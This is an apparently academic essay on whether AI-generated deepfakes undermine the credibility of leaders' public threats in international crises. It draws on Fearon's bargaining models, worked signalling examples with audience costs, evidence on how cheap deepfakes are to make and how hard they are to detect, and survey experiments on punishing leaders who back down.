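# Synthetic Media and the Credibility of Public Signals in International Crises

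## Crises, public signals and fabricated media

An international crisis is a confrontation between states that carries a real chance of war. Each government tries to work out how far the other will go, partly from public evidence such as threats, warnings, promises to allies and troop movements. Synthetic media are images, audio, video or text generated or altered with AI. By 2026 almost anyone can use AI tools to show a president giving a speech that never happened. The worry is that such fabrications could damage crisis stability, in which neither side has strong reason to escalate or strike first. That worry depends on a theory of why public statements matter to an adversary.

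### Why states fight when both would prefer a settlement

War harms both sides, so whatever division of land or influence it ends in, the two governments would have done better to agree on that division beforehand. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked what stops them from reaching such an agreement.

In Fearon's example, two states are dividing $100. If they go to war, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth $30 to each of them (half of $100, less $20), so neither should accept a settlement of less than $30. But any split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31 leaves both better off than fighting. More generally, let *p* be the probability that state A defeats state B, and let *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> be their costs of war as fractions of the prize. Any settlement that gives A a share between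 *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub> is then better for both sides than war. The result needs three assumptions, which Fearon considers mild: there is some true probability of victory, leaders do not like gambling for its own sake, and the two sides can divide whatever is at stake.

A range of acceptable bargains therefore nearly always exists, but neither side knows where it lies because neither can see the other's resolve, meaning its willingness to fight over the issue at stake. The model's cost terms include resolve, since they measure the harm of war relative to the value of winning.

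An example with invented figures shows how this leads to war. As before, $100 is at stake, the odds are even and war costs A $20. A makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. War costs B $5 if B is resolved and $40 if it is not, so a resolved B will fight rather than take less than $45, while an unresolved B will settle for $10. A can avoid war by offering $45 and keeping $55. If A offers $10 instead, it keeps $90 if B is unresolved but faces a war worth $30 to it on average if B is resolved. The lower offer has the higher expected return if A puts the chance that B is unresolved above about 42 per cent. A then risks a war that it would have avoided with better information.

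B could remove that risk by telling A the truth, if A had reason to believe it. But an unresolved B would also gain by claiming to be resolved, because A would raise its offer from $10 to $45 if it believed the claim. A therefore learns nothing from the claim and makes the same offer as before. Fearon proves that, in the model generally, an announcement that changes nobody's payoffs does not change the risk of war, setting aside cases in which A chooses among demands at random.

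Fearon's historical example is the weeks before the First World War. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia. This was true, but it had little effect in Berlin because German leaders knew that Russia would talk this way whether or not it meant to fight. Three days earlier the German secretary of state had written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, concealed how firmly Germany backed Austria, partly so as not to look like the aggressor, and pretended to go along with British proposals for a conference. As a result, the British foreign secretary may have realised too late that Germany needed a stronger warning. It came on 29 July, when backing down had become harder for both Austria and Germany.

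Not every war fits this pattern. Fearon gives equal weight to commitment problems, in which a bargain fails because one side would have reason to break it later. Clearer communication does not solve this problem. States also hide facts about their strength that would lose their value once revealed. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan knew far more than Russia about the two armies' relative strength, but it could hardly explain this without revealing its plan of attack. Public signals mainly convey resolve, so damage to them matters most in crises where the two sides misjudge each other's resolve.

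### Signals, cheap talk and costly commitments

A signal is a statement or act from which a rival can infer a government's resolve or intentions. Cheap talk is a statement that a government can make or go back on without penalty, so both resolved and unresolved governments can make it. The Russian warning of 21 July was close to cheap talk.

A wage dispute shows how a speaker can make a threat more credible. A strike would cost the firm sales and the workers wages, and the firm does not know how long the workers would hold out. If the union's leader tells the manager in private that the workers will strike if offered less than 5 per cent, that is cheap talk, because the leader of a half-hearted union would say it too. If the leader instead promises the whole membership at an open meeting never to sign for less, then signing for 4 per cent may lose the leader the next union election. This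 is tying hands, which means signalling by making it damaging to back down later. The penalty the leader fears is an audience cost, which in international politics means the political penalty a leader suffers for making a public threat or commitment and then backing down. The union could also signal by sinking costs, which means spending money up front that it cannot recover whatever happens later, for example by renting a strike headquarters before the talks begin.

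The terms "tying hands" and "sinking costs" come from Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), where the standard example of sinking costs is the mobilisation of troops. Real cases seldom involve only one of the two. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, notes that mobilisation costs money whatever the outcome but also ties hands, because it raises the chance of winning and so makes fighting more attractive. Unless it is secret, it also has an audience. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, recalls that Fearon read President Clinton's massive military build-up against Haiti this way, attributing much of its force as a signal to the audience costs it created.

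A signal's credibility depends on its cost to a sender who is bluffing. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) argues that, to be credible, an honest, resolved state must do something that a less resolved state would not copy, but that the act need not hurt the honest state at all. Audience costs fit this condition well. A leader who really will fight risks almost nothing by making a threat, because that leader never expects to retreat, whereas a bluffer risks incurring those costs by backing down.

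The size of a signal's cost also matters. In experiments on four kinds of costly signal, Quek found that low-cost tied-hands signals were no more believable than costless ones, while high-cost signals were much more believable. If that pattern holds between governments, anything that shrinks the expected penalty for retreat could make a threat no more believable than a costless one, rather than just slightly weaker.

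An effective threat also needs a believable promise of restraint. "Stop or I'll shoot" works only if the other person believes that stopping will prevent the shot. Yoder takes this observation from Thomas Schelling, the economist who brought the idea of tying hands into the study of foreign policy in the 1950s. A rival who expects an attack in any case has no reason to give way. Crisis stability therefore depends on believable restraint as much as on believable threats, and Yoder argues that restraint is harder to signal.

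### What it takes to fake a leader in 2026

A deepfake is synthetic audio or video of a real person saying or doing something they never said or did. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues, 2026) lists several methods: face swaps, animating one person's face with another's expressions, lip-syncing to a new soundtrack, voice cloning, and generating whole scenes from a written description. Scene generation lets people invent events, such as an attack that never took place, as well as alter speeches. A cheapfake is deceptive media made without AI, such as old footage of an explosion with a new caption. Cheapfakes have always needed almost no skill, so the effect of AI has to be measured against a world that already had them.

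The cost of making a deepfake has changed quickly. In March 2022, a fake video of President Volodymyr Zelenskyy telling Ukrainians to lay down their arms appeared on a Ukrainian news site and then spread on social media. *Deepfakes and International Conflict* (Byman, Gao and colleagues, 2023) calls it the first high-profile use of a deepfake in an armed conflict. The paper also describes what was needed to make a good deepfake at the time, based on a research system built at Northwestern University. An actor recorded 15 to 20 minutes of video. The operator added a headshot and a voice recording of the target, and the system trained for several hours on hardware that might cost up to $10,000. The operator also needed a reasonable background in machine learning. These requirements were within reach of any intelligence agency but few private citizens.

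Most of those requirements have since gone. The computer scientist Siwei Lyu wrote in Fortune (2025) that a few seconds of recorded speech are now enough for a convincing voice clone. In an article published by the University at Buffalo (2026), Lyu described the technical barrier as almost zero, because a user can describe an idea, have a chatbot draft the script, and get a polished clip from a video tool within minutes. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2026, as quoted by the security managers' association ASIS International, describes many of the tools as free or low-cost and usable anonymously. One vendor's advertised prices imply a cost of about $0.25 for a one-minute video of a talking avatar. Such a clip may not convincingly imitate a head of government, but a hundred failed attempts would cost only $25.

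NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, tested whether OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 would illustrate false claims. Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025), in *OpenAI's Sora*, report that it produced realistic videos for 16 of 20 claims. Five of the claims came from Russian disinformation operations, and The Decoder's *The long predicted deepfake dystopia has arrived with Sora 2* reports that each of those took less than five minutes. OpenAI said that Sora blocked depictions of public figures, so the test does not show that Sora would have produced a video of a president. Such videos could still be made by other means. DW's *Fact check* (2025) reports that by the end of 2025 content farms, which mass-produce clips to suit social media algorithms, were regularly making fake videos of Friedrich Merz, Keir Starmer and Donald Trump, all of them in office.

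The cost of checking recordings has not fallen as fast as the cost of faking them. Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) showed Sora videos without watermarks to three leading chatbots, which failed to identify them as AI-generated between 78 and 95 per cent of the time. Chatbots are not forensic tools, but many people will turn to them first. Specialists are struggling too. Hany Farid, who has built tools for spotting deepfakes, said in July 2026 that the newest deepfakes evade them (Iowa Public Radio, *He's trained in spotting deepfakes*, 2026). Gazis and colleagues describe a general imbalance of costs, in which making a fake is cheaper than thoroughly authenticating a recording. Authentication can also take too long in a crisis, when a government may have to respond before the analysts finish.

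Governments at war already dispute what videos prove. In February 2026 a Tomahawk cruise missile hit an elementary school in Iran and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* recounts that President Trump at first suggested the missile might have belonged to another country, and that Iran released video as evidence that it was American. When the public cannot settle such a question, it is harder to hold anyone to a promise about it.

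### The argument, premise by premise

The case for expecting synthetic media to make crises more dangerous joins the theory of signals to these changes in technology. It has five premises:

1. Public signals help to keep crises stable, because they let rivals learn each other's resolve without fighting.
2. Such signals inform because retreat is costly: a leader who makes a public threat and backs down pays for it.
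3. That cost needs an audience that knows what the leader said and what the leader then did.
4. Fabricated media damage that knowledge.
5. Rival governments rely on the signals that fabrication damages.

All five must hold for the conclusion to follow, and some were in dispute long before deepfakes. On the first, Fearon himself warns that costly signals can raise the risk of war, since the most convincing ones work by making war more likely if the other side does not yield. Reiter (2025) challenges the second on historical grounds in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, arguing that states mostly avoid tying their hands because they fear being dragged into the wrong war more than they value being believed. If Reiter is right, fabrication threatens a tool that governments use less than the theory implies. The fifth is open to doubt because governments have embassies, intelligence services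 and private lines to one another, so they need not rely on a video clip to learn of an ultimatum.

The fourth premise covers four kinds of harm. Forgery adds a threat, concession or attack that never happened to the public record. Disbelief leads a rival or a domestic public to dismiss a genuine warning as fake. Denial lets a leader who did make a threat escape the penalty for retreat by calling the recording false, which is one form of what scholars call the liar's dividend. Lingering false belief, the slowest of the four, occurs when people accept that a video was fabricated but still judge the rival, or their own leader, partly by what they saw in it.

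## How the cost of retreat makes a threat informative

Political scientists have used small mathematical models to work out how the cost of retreat affects credibility. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon 1994) treats a crisis as a contest of endurance in which each leader chooses at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. The audience cost of backing down grows as the public confrontation continues. Fearon's 1997 paper on tying hands and sinking costs reduces the contest to one signal and one reply, which makes the mechanism easier to see.

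### Who moves and who knows what

Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Signals for Deterrence*, use a recent version of the shorter game. One state, the defender, holds something that another state, the challenger, wants. The game has four steps:

1. The defender learns how much it values the prize, and therefore whether it is resolved. The challenger knows only how common resolved defenders are.
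2. The defender decides whether to threaten publicly that it will fight, and how large an audience cost to stake on the threat.
3. The challenger sees the threat and decides whether to attack. The defender does not know how much the challenger wants the prize.
4. If the challenger attacks, the defender either fights or gives up the prize. A defender that made a threat and then gives up the prize pays the audience cost.

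A resolved defender would rather fight than give up the prize, even if nobody at home were watching, while an unresolved one would rather give it up. A threat can reveal which kind the defender is only when both kinds exist.

The challenger has to weigh an easy gain against a possible war. Let *μ* be the challenger's estimate, after seeing the threat, of the probability that the defender will fight. Let *v* be the value of the prize to the challenger, *c* the challenger's cost of war and *p* the defender's chance of winning. An attack brings the challenger *v* if the defender gives way and (1 − *p*)*v* − *c* on average if the defender fights. Staying out brings nothing. Attacking is therefore worthwhile when

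(1 − *μ*)*v* + *μ*[(1 − *p*)*v* − *c*] > 0, which is the same as *v* > *μc*/(1 − *μp*).

The right-hand side rises with *μ*, so the more likely a fight seems, the more a challenger must value the prize before it will attack. A threat can therefore deter by raising *μ*, but it raises *μ* only if defenders who will fight make threats more often than defenders who will not.

Challengers for whom *v* is greater than *c*/(1 − *p*) would attack even if they were certain of a fight. Slantchev writes in *Military Threats* (2011) that a coercive threat must persuade the opponent that violence is likely enough to follow a refusal, and must make fighting unpleasant enough compared with giving in. Audience costs help only with persuasion. They do not make the war itself worse for the challenger, so they cannot stop a challenger that would accept the war.

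If a defender can back down from a threat without penalty, the threat is cheap talk, because an unresolved defender that threatens and then gives way ends up in the same position as if it had stayed silent. An audience cost makes giving way after a threat worse than giving way after silence. This difference matters only to unresolved defenders, because resolved ones would not give way.

### A worked illustration

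An example with invented numbers shows how much the size of the cost matters. Suppose that 40 per cent of defenders are resolved. For an unresolved defender, keeping the prize is worth 10, giving it up without having made a threat is worth 0, and fighting is worth −20. Suppose also that 40 per cent of challengers are determined, meaning that they attack even when they are sure of a fight. The other 60 per cent are cautious. They attack if they put the chance of meeting a resolved defender below one half, hold back if they put it above one half, and are indifferent at exactly one half.

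If defenders have no way to signal, cautious challengers know only that 40 per cent of defenders are resolved. That is below one half, so they attack, as do determined challengers. Unresolved defenders give up the prize and resolved defenders fight, so war occurs in 40 per cent of crises. Cautious challengers fight 24 of the 40 wars in every 100 crises, and they would have stayed out of all 24 if they had known the defender was resolved.

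Now suppose that a leader who threatens and then retreats incurs an audience cost of 16. If challengers believe every threat, a bluffer keeps the prize 60 per cent of the time and has to retreat from a determined challenger the other 40 per cent. Bluffing therefore yields an average of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 16 = −0.4, slightly worse than the 0 from staying silent. No unresolved defender bluffs, so challengers are right to believe threats, which makes this a separating outcome. War occurs only when a resolved defender meets a determined challenger, which happens in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 per cent of cases. Bluffing stops being profitable at an audience cost of 15, where 0.6 × 10 equals 0.4 × 15.

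With an audience cost of 10, that outcome cannot last. If challengers believed every threat, a bluff would gain an average of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, so all unresolved defenders would bluff. But then only 40 per cent of threats would come from resolved defenders, the cautious challengers would stop believing them, and every bluffer would lose 10. In the outcome that can last, called semi-separating, some unresolved defenders bluff and challengers attack some of the defenders that make threats. Two conditions determine this outcome.

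The number of bluffs has to leave cautious challengers indifferent between attacking and holding back. This requires exactly half of all threats to be genuine. In 100 crises, all 40 resolved defenders make threats, so 40 of the 60 unresolved defenders, or two thirds, must bluff.

The number of attacks has to leave unresolved defenders indifferent between bluffing and silence. Let *r* be the share of threats that challengers test by attacking, and let *a* be the audience cost. A bluffer keeps a prize worth 10 with probability 1 − *r* and pays *a* with probability *r*. Silence is worth 0, so

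10(1 − *r*) − *ar* = 0, which gives *r* = 10/(10 + *a*).

At a retreat cost of 10, challengers therefore test half of all threats. Determined challengers account for 40 percentage points of this, and the one in six cautious challengers who test account for the other 10. War occurs when a tested threat came from a resolved defender, which happens in 0.4 × 0.5 = 20 per cent of cases. At a retreat cost of 5, challengers test two thirds of threats and war occurs in about 27 per cent of cases.

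| Audience cost | Unresolved defenders who bluff | Threats that challengers test | Crises that end in war | Crises in which a bluffer retreats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No signal available | – | – | 40% | – |
| 5 | two thirds | 67% | about 27% | about 27% |
| 10 | two thirds | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 16 | none | 40% | 16% | 0% |

When the cost of retreat falls from 10 to 5, challengers test threats more often, because the smaller penalty would otherwise make bluffing too attractive. As a result, bluffing is no more common than before. The extra wars all involve resolved defenders who told the truth. Their threats are less effective because bluffers now lose less by retreating.

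The illustration also shows that credibility need not fall smoothly as the cost shrinks. At any cost above 15, a cautious challenger who hears a threat can be certain that the defender is resolved, but at any positive cost below 15, the threat raises the challenger's estimated probability of resolve only from 40 to 50 per cent. A fall in the audience cost from 30 to 16 would therefore not make threats less credible, whereas after a fall from 16 to 10, some unresolved defenders would start to bluff. Quek found a similar jump between low-cost and high-cost signals in experiments.

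### Revealing resolve and creating it

An audience cost of 16 does not change what an unresolved defender would do if attacked. Retreat would cost 16 and war would cost 20, so the defender would still retreat. But the audience cost makes it unwise for such a defender to threaten at all, so a threat reveals resolve that the defender already had.

A larger penalty for retreat can create resolve. If the penalty were 25, any defender that had made a threat would rather fight than give way. Sawada and colleagues distinguish this effect from signalling because it would work even if the challenger learned nothing about how much the defender valued the prize, as long as the challenger knew that the defender had made retreat worse for itself than fighting.

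An unresolved defender will not always want to bind itself in this way. In the illustration, binding itself would give the defender a 60 per cent chance of gaining 10 and a 40 per cent chance of losing 20, an average of −2, so it would rather stay silent. If it would lose only 14 from war, the average would be 0.4 and it would choose to bind itself. With an audience cost above 14, every defender would then threaten, and would fight if attacked. This lock-in would deter all cautious challengers, but it is also dangerous because every determined challenger would now meet resistance, so war would occur in 40 per cent of crises.

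Sawada and colleagues give a general rule for how large the audience cost has to be. Let *F* be the share of challengers that would hold back if they were certain of a fight. The cost must reach the smaller of two amounts:

- the cost at which bluffing stops being profitable, which is *F*/(1 − *F*) times the value of the prize to an unresolved defender
- the loss that an unresolved defender would suffer from war

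In the illustration these are 15 and 20, so audience costs work by revealing resolve. When war costs 14, they work by creating it.

The difference also depends on what a domestic audience punishes. In *The accountability of politicians in international crises and the nature of audience cost*, Ashworth and Ramsay (2024) observe that scholars often treat two penalties as interchangeable. Citizens may punish a leader more for threatening and backing down than for staying out of the crisis, and they may punish a leader more for settling than for going on to fight. Retreat need only be worse for the leader than having stayed out to discourage bluffing, but it must be worse than war to create resolve. Evidence that voters dislike broken threats therefore does not by itself show that they push leaders into fighting.

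Both effects build over time in Fearon's 1994 model. Early in a crisis the penalty for retreat is small, so a leader who does not intend to fight can back down with little penalty. The longer a leader stays in, the more likely that leader is to be willing to fight, so each side learns about the other by watching whether it stays. The penalty also grows for those who stay, and a leader who would have settled in the first week may prefer war by the fourth. Fearon concluded that audience costs let leaders learn an adversary's true preferences, and therefore whether and when an attack makes sense.

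In the 1994 model, observable measures of military strength and of the interests at stake have no direct effect on who backs down once a crisis has begun, because leaders already took them into account when deciding whether to enter it. From then on, the side that can generate larger audience costs is always less likely to back down. Fearon suggested that democracies have this advantage over other states because they have stronger domestic audiences, and that they should therefore be able to signal their intentions more clearly. The mathematics supports the claim about audience costs, but applying it to democracies requires the further assumption that democratic publics punish retreat more heavily than the elites of an authoritarian state do.

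### When leaders cannot make retreat costly enough

In Fearon's 1997 model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. A resolved leader who can make the penalty for backing down as large as necessary will choose one that no bluffer would risk. Leaders do bluff if that penalty is limited, as it might be for a leader with a safe majority, an indifferent public or a forgiving party.

Kurizaki and Whang (2015), in *Detecting Audience Costs in International Disputes*, studied a game in which leaders cannot choose the size of the audience cost. Unlike in the illustration, the state making the threat is the one that wants a change. It decides whether to challenge, its target decides whether to resist, and the challenger then stands firm or backs down. As the audience cost shrinks, the outcome changes from separating to semi-separating and then to pooling. In the pooling outcome, resolved and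 unresolved states both make the threat, so the target learns nothing from it.

Pooling, where every defender makes a threat, never occurs in the illustration because only 40 per cent of defenders are resolved. If every defender made a threat, cautious challengers would attack and the bluffers would regret bluffing. If 60 per cent were resolved, cautious challengers would hold back even when every defender made a threat, because the chance of meeting a resolved one would be above one half. All unresolved defenders would then bluff at any audience cost below 15.

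War would then occur in 24 per cent of crises however large the audience cost, and even if nobody could signal. The cautious challengers never fight a resolved defender, because they already suspect that most defenders would fight. Weaker signals are therefore most dangerous when rivals start out doubting each other's resolve. If a rival is already inclined to believe a threat, losing the signal may change very little.

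In Sawada and colleagues' more general model, war is more likely than under full separation whenever audience costs are too small either to stop bluffing or to make unresolved defenders fight. Challengers in this model vary continuously in how much they want the prize, so some are always close to attacking, and a little extra doubt is enough to make them attack. As in the illustration, the share of threats that challengers test in the semi-separating range is the value of the prize to an unresolved defender divided by the sum of that value and the audience cost. This share rises as the cost falls, and bluffing becomes more common. Once every defender makes threats, the threats carry no information, so a further fall in the cost does not change the risk of war.

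The cost of retreat needed to stop bluffing is highest when most challengers are easy to deter, because a bluff will then usually work. If only 20 per cent of the challengers in the illustration were determined, the cost would have to reach 0.8 × 10/0.2 = 40 to make bluffing unprofitable, rather than 15. In a numerical example from Sawada and colleagues, the largest possible audience cost is 0.6. When the certainty of resistance would deter two fifths of challengers, a cost of about 0.53 is enough to stop bluffing. When it would deter two thirds, the required cost rises to 1.02, which exceeds the maximum.

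Sawada and colleagues find that lowering the largest possible audience cost can make the defender better off on average. While some unresolved defenders are still staying silent, a higher audience cost discourages bluffing and helps resolved defenders by making their threats more effective. Once all unresolved defenders are bluffing, a higher cost only increases the penalty they suffer when a challenger calls the bluff. A government might therefore have little reason to protect the conditions that create audience costs, even if other states would benefit from clearer signals.

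### Estimating costs that leaders avoid paying

It is hard to tell where real crises fall in this range. Audience costs become visible only when a leader retreats and incurs them, and leaders who face large ones take care to avoid having to retreat. The penalties historians can observe therefore tend to be small. In the illustration, an audience cost of 16 has a large effect on behaviour, but no leader ever incurs it, so a study only of leaders who had backed down would not detect it.

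Kurizaki and Whang tried to get round this problem by working backwards from what states did, asking which payoffs would make the observed outcomes most likely if leaders behaved as the model predicts. Their slides for a 2014 talk, *Detecting Audience Costs in International Disputes & Informational Effects of Audience Costs*, describe data on 93 crises between pairs of states from 1919 to 1939, plus 2,094 cases in which nobody issued a challenge. The target conceded in 44 of the crises, the challenger backed down in 12, and both sides stood firm in 37.

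Kurizaki and Whang estimated that leaders fared worse if they backed down from a challenge than if they had never made it. The model defines this difference as the audience cost. The estimated cost rose with a country's democracy score, and it was so large that they could not distinguish it statistically from the cost of war. Larger audience costs also made the target more likely to give way. In the published article, they conclude that leaders of many kinds of regime face audience costs, and that leaders of highly democratic states may sometimes prefer war to making concessions.

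These estimates are evidence that the mechanism can account for real crises, but they depend heavily on the model. Kurizaki and Whang assume that leaders bargained as the theory describes, then calculate the penalties that would explain their choices, so a different account of the same crises could produce different numbers. The estimates also rest on only 12 retreats, all from a period before television. In their robustness checks, Kurizaki and Whang could not always rule out an audience cost of zero for very young and highly undemocratic states.

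Other researchers doubt that the costs are often so large. Sawada and colleagues suggest that it may be more realistic to assume a limited ability to create audience costs, citing historical studies that found few large ones. Survey experiments test the public's reaction more directly, but they also have problems.

### Paying in advance

A government that cannot make retreat costly enough at home may be able to sink costs up front instead. In the illustration, an unresolved defender that convinced every cautious challenger would keep the prize 60 per cent of the time, an expected gain of 0.6 × 10 = 6. If a resolved defender spends 6 on a visible mobilisation, an unresolved one gains nothing by copying it. War then occurs in 16 per cent of crises, the same share as with an audience cost of 16.

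The disadvantage is that the resolved defender loses the 6 even when the signal works. An audience cost must be at least 15 to have the same effect, but nobody incurs it, because resolved defenders fight and unresolved ones stay silent. Fearon found that leaders therefore do better on average by tying hands, even though this can carry a greater risk of war. But Sawada and colleagues show that a defender does better by sinking costs if leaders can create only small audience costs and resolved defenders are rare enough.

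A state can signal at even lower cost if it can commit in advance to a rule. Under the scheme that Sawada and colleagues propose, a government decides before a crisis which costly action it will take if it turns out to be resolved and which it will take if it does not, but it remains free to fight or give way later. Because the rule prevents an unresolved government from copying a resolved one, the action no longer has to be expensive enough to deter imitators, and the smallest visible expense is enough.

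The rule can reverse the usual meaning of a costly signal. If most governments are likely to be resolved, the least costly arrangement is for the rare unresolved ones to send the signal and the resolved ones to do nothing. A rival can then infer from inaction that the government will fight. Sawada and colleagues show that, when audience costs are too small, this scheme leaves the defender better off than relying on audience costs and makes war less likely.

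They suggest that laws or automated systems could hold a government to such a rule, and they point to military alert levels as a partial precedent. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, the American alert was both informative and costly. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, advised against lowering it because the Soviet Union would notice at once and take it as a sign. But he also wanted the bombers to stand down as soon as possible, because the alert was using up large quantities of spare parts.

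An outside threat can trigger an alert, but it is much harder to see how a law could make a government disclose its own lack of resolve. Officials would have to report how much their leaders cared about the prize, and they would have a strong incentive to exaggerate. The scheme's advantages depend on the assumption that the rule is binding. Sawada and colleagues leave for future research the case where a government can change the plan or interfere with the algorithm once a crisis begins.

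### What everyone has to know

The models represent an audience cost as a single number and assume that a leader always incurs the cost after failing to carry out a threat. In practice, the leader incurs it only if an audience has heard the threat, attributes it to the leader, remembers it and recognises the retreat. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco, 2018) counts a free press among the factors that affect the size of the costs, which makes sense if people must learn of a retreat before they can punish it.

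Both the domestic audience and the rival have to hear the threat. If only the domestic audience hears it, the leader takes on a risk without deterring anyone. In the illustration, cautious challengers would still rely on the base rate of 40 per cent and attack. If only the rival hears it but wrongly believes the leader's public did too, an unresolved leader can bluff without that risk. The rival therefore needs some idea of both what the leader said and what the leader's public knows.

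A warning from a general or a party ally commits the leader only if people take it as the leader's own and remember it for as long as the crisis lasts. Remembering matters especially in Fearon's 1994 model, where the penalty for backing down grows through a long public confrontation. A leader who has repeated a threat for a month has more to lose than one who made it yesterday, provided that people still know what the leader said.

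Retreat is easy to recognise in the models, because the challenger attacks and the defender either fights or does not. Real crises often end less clearly. If a leader promises "serious consequences" and then imposes sanctions, the public may disagree about whether the leader backed down. A promise to fight if troops cross a particular river leaves less room for disagreement, but the public still needs to know whether the troops crossed it.

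The challenger in these models also sees the signal perfectly. Sawada and colleagues suggest that later work should account for the effort of processing information, since an adversary might misinterpret actions that look too much alike. An adversary could also misinterpret statements if it cannot easily tell a firm commitment from a routine warning.

When any of these conditions is in doubt, a leader's decision depends on the expected penalty. Suppose the full penalty for retreat is 16, but the leader has a one-in-four chance of escaping it because the public never settles what happened. The expected penalty is then 12. In the illustration, this is low enough for bluffing to begin, and war occurs in about 18 per cent of crises instead of 16 per cent. If the full penalty were 30, the expected penalty would be 22.5, and still nobody would bluff. The harm done by uncertainty about the facts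 therefore depends on how severe the full penalty is.

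## Whether audiences punish leaders who back down

Fabricated media can weaken the penalty for backing down only if the public imposes one. Leaders who fear a heavy penalty seldom back down, so the penalty is hard to observe in real crises. Political scientists have therefore described hypothetical crises to survey respondents and varied what the leader says and does.

### What survey experiments have found

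Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, provided the first direct evidence, using experiments in American opinion surveys. Respondents read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. In one version, the US president said the United States would stay out, and it did. In another, the president threatened to send troops if the attack continued, but sent none when it continued. Tomz randomly varied other details, including the invader's power and motives, so that the result would not depend on one kind of crisis.

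The United States stayed out in both versions, so the difference in opinion measures the effect of the empty threat. The threat reduced support for the president by 16 percentage points, and the drop was larger the further the president had escalated before backing down. When Tomz asked people why they disapproved, 72 per cent cited the president's inconsistency.

*Backing Out or Backing In* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015) reused the scenario with 2,226 Americans recruited online in 2014. It added versions in which the president carried out the threat, and versions in which the president promised to stay out but then sent troops. In some versions, the president cited new information as the reason for changing course.

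| What the president said | What the president did | Respondents who approved |
|---|---|---|
| Will stay out | Stayed out | 51% |
| Will send troops if the attack continues | Sent none | 29% |
| Will send troops if the attack continues | Sent none, citing new information | 65% |
| Will send troops if the attack continues | Sent troops | 53% |
| Will stay out | Sent troops | 41% |
| Will stay out | Sent troops, citing new information | 51% |

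The president lost 22 points (51 against 29) after an unexplained retreat from a threat. Breaking a promise to stay out led to a loss of 12 (53 against 41), which suggests that respondents dislike inconsistency itself and not only weakness. Levy and colleagues suggest that the second loss may be smaller because a threat specifies what will trigger it, whereas people may hear "we will stay out" as "we will stay out for now". That vagueness makes it harder to say that the president broke the promise.

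The sample was unusually young, with people under 44 making up 86 per cent of it, compared with 44 per cent of American adults. But the results were similar when Levy and colleagues looked separately at groups such as men, women and graduates, and their estimate is statistically compatible with the one from Tomz's survey. Americans penalise leaders who make empty threats in this kind of experiment.

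### Punishing the retreat or punishing the threat

It is less clear what audiences are penalising. Kertzer and Brutger (2016) argue in *Decomposing Audience Costs* that audiences may impose two different penalties: the traditional audience cost, for inconsistency, and a "belligerence cost", for threatening force at all. Comparing a president who stays out with one who threatens and then retreats captures both, since the second president has made a threat as well as broken it.

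Of the two penalties, only the one for inconsistency ties the leader's hands, because the leader can avoid it by carrying out the threat. A voter who opposed the threat from the start will disapprove whether the leader fights or retreats, so that voter's anger gives the leader no reason to follow through. In the bargaining model's terms, a belligerence cost resembles a sunk cost, because resolved leaders and bluffers both incur it as soon as they make the threat.

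Fabrication would also affect punishment for belligerence and punishment for inconsistency differently. People can punish a leader for belligerence once they know the leader made a threat, but they can punish inconsistency only if they also know about the retreat and see that it contradicts the threat.

The figures from Levy and colleagues can be used to roughly separate the penalty for making a threat from the penalty for backing down. A president who threatened and then fought did about as well as one who stayed out (53 against 51 per cent), so there is no sign of an average penalty for belligerence. A president who threatened and then backed down did 24 points worse than one who threatened and fought (29 against 53 per cent). However, respondents assessing the president who fought were judging the war as well as the threat. Hawks who liked the war may have offset doves who disliked the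 threat, and the average would then hide a penalty for belligerence among doves.

Researchers also disagree about why inconsistency bothers people. The theory usually assumes that voters worry about the country's reputation. Nomikos and Sambanis (2019), in *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs*, question the evidence for that and argue that the scenarios in earlier experiments did not separate several possible explanations. One alternative is that voters see an empty threat as a sign of incompetence. Levy and colleagues found more support for the reputation explanation. In their follow-up questions, doubts about whether other countries would believe future American promises explained much of the disapproval, while judgements of competence had a smaller and less consistent effect.

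The result most damaging to the theory is in the table's third row, where a president who retreated after citing new information was 14 points more popular than one who had never made a threat. In an earlier experiment by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz, the difference was 6 points and not statistically significant, so the reward may not be real. But neither experiment found a penalty when the president gave a reason.

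The respondents had unusually good grounds for accepting the reason, because they read as fact that the president had received new information and that military experts agreed with the change of course. In a real crisis, the opposition might call the reason an excuse. When Levy and colleagues tested the two elements separately, each reduced the penalty, the new information slightly more than the experts' agreement. The 22-point loss therefore applies to a president who backs down without explanation, which few presidents would do.

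### Whether a rival expects the punishment

An audience cost can make a threat credible only if the rival knows about it. In October 2025, Takei, Moon and Imada put 1,404 Americans in the rival's position (*Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, 2026). In their scenario, "Country A" objects to an American military base in a neighbouring state. In half the versions, its leader threatens to remove the base by force. The United States says it will keep the base, and Country A does nothing.

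Respondents expected the leader's approval among Country A's own people to be 28.6 points lower after an empty threat than after no threat. Before learning how the crisis ended, they also judged how likely Country A was to attack if the United States kept the base. A threat raised the share who thought an attack likely by 21.8 points when Country A was a democracy and by 23.7 points when it was a dictatorship.

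The experiment shows that ordinary people can work out that a foreign leader's public would punish a bluff. It does not show that people would work this out unprompted, because the question directed them to Country A's public. It also does not prove that the expected punishment made the threat believable. Takei and colleagues acknowledge that public threats may work in other ways, such as by putting a country's international reputation at risk.

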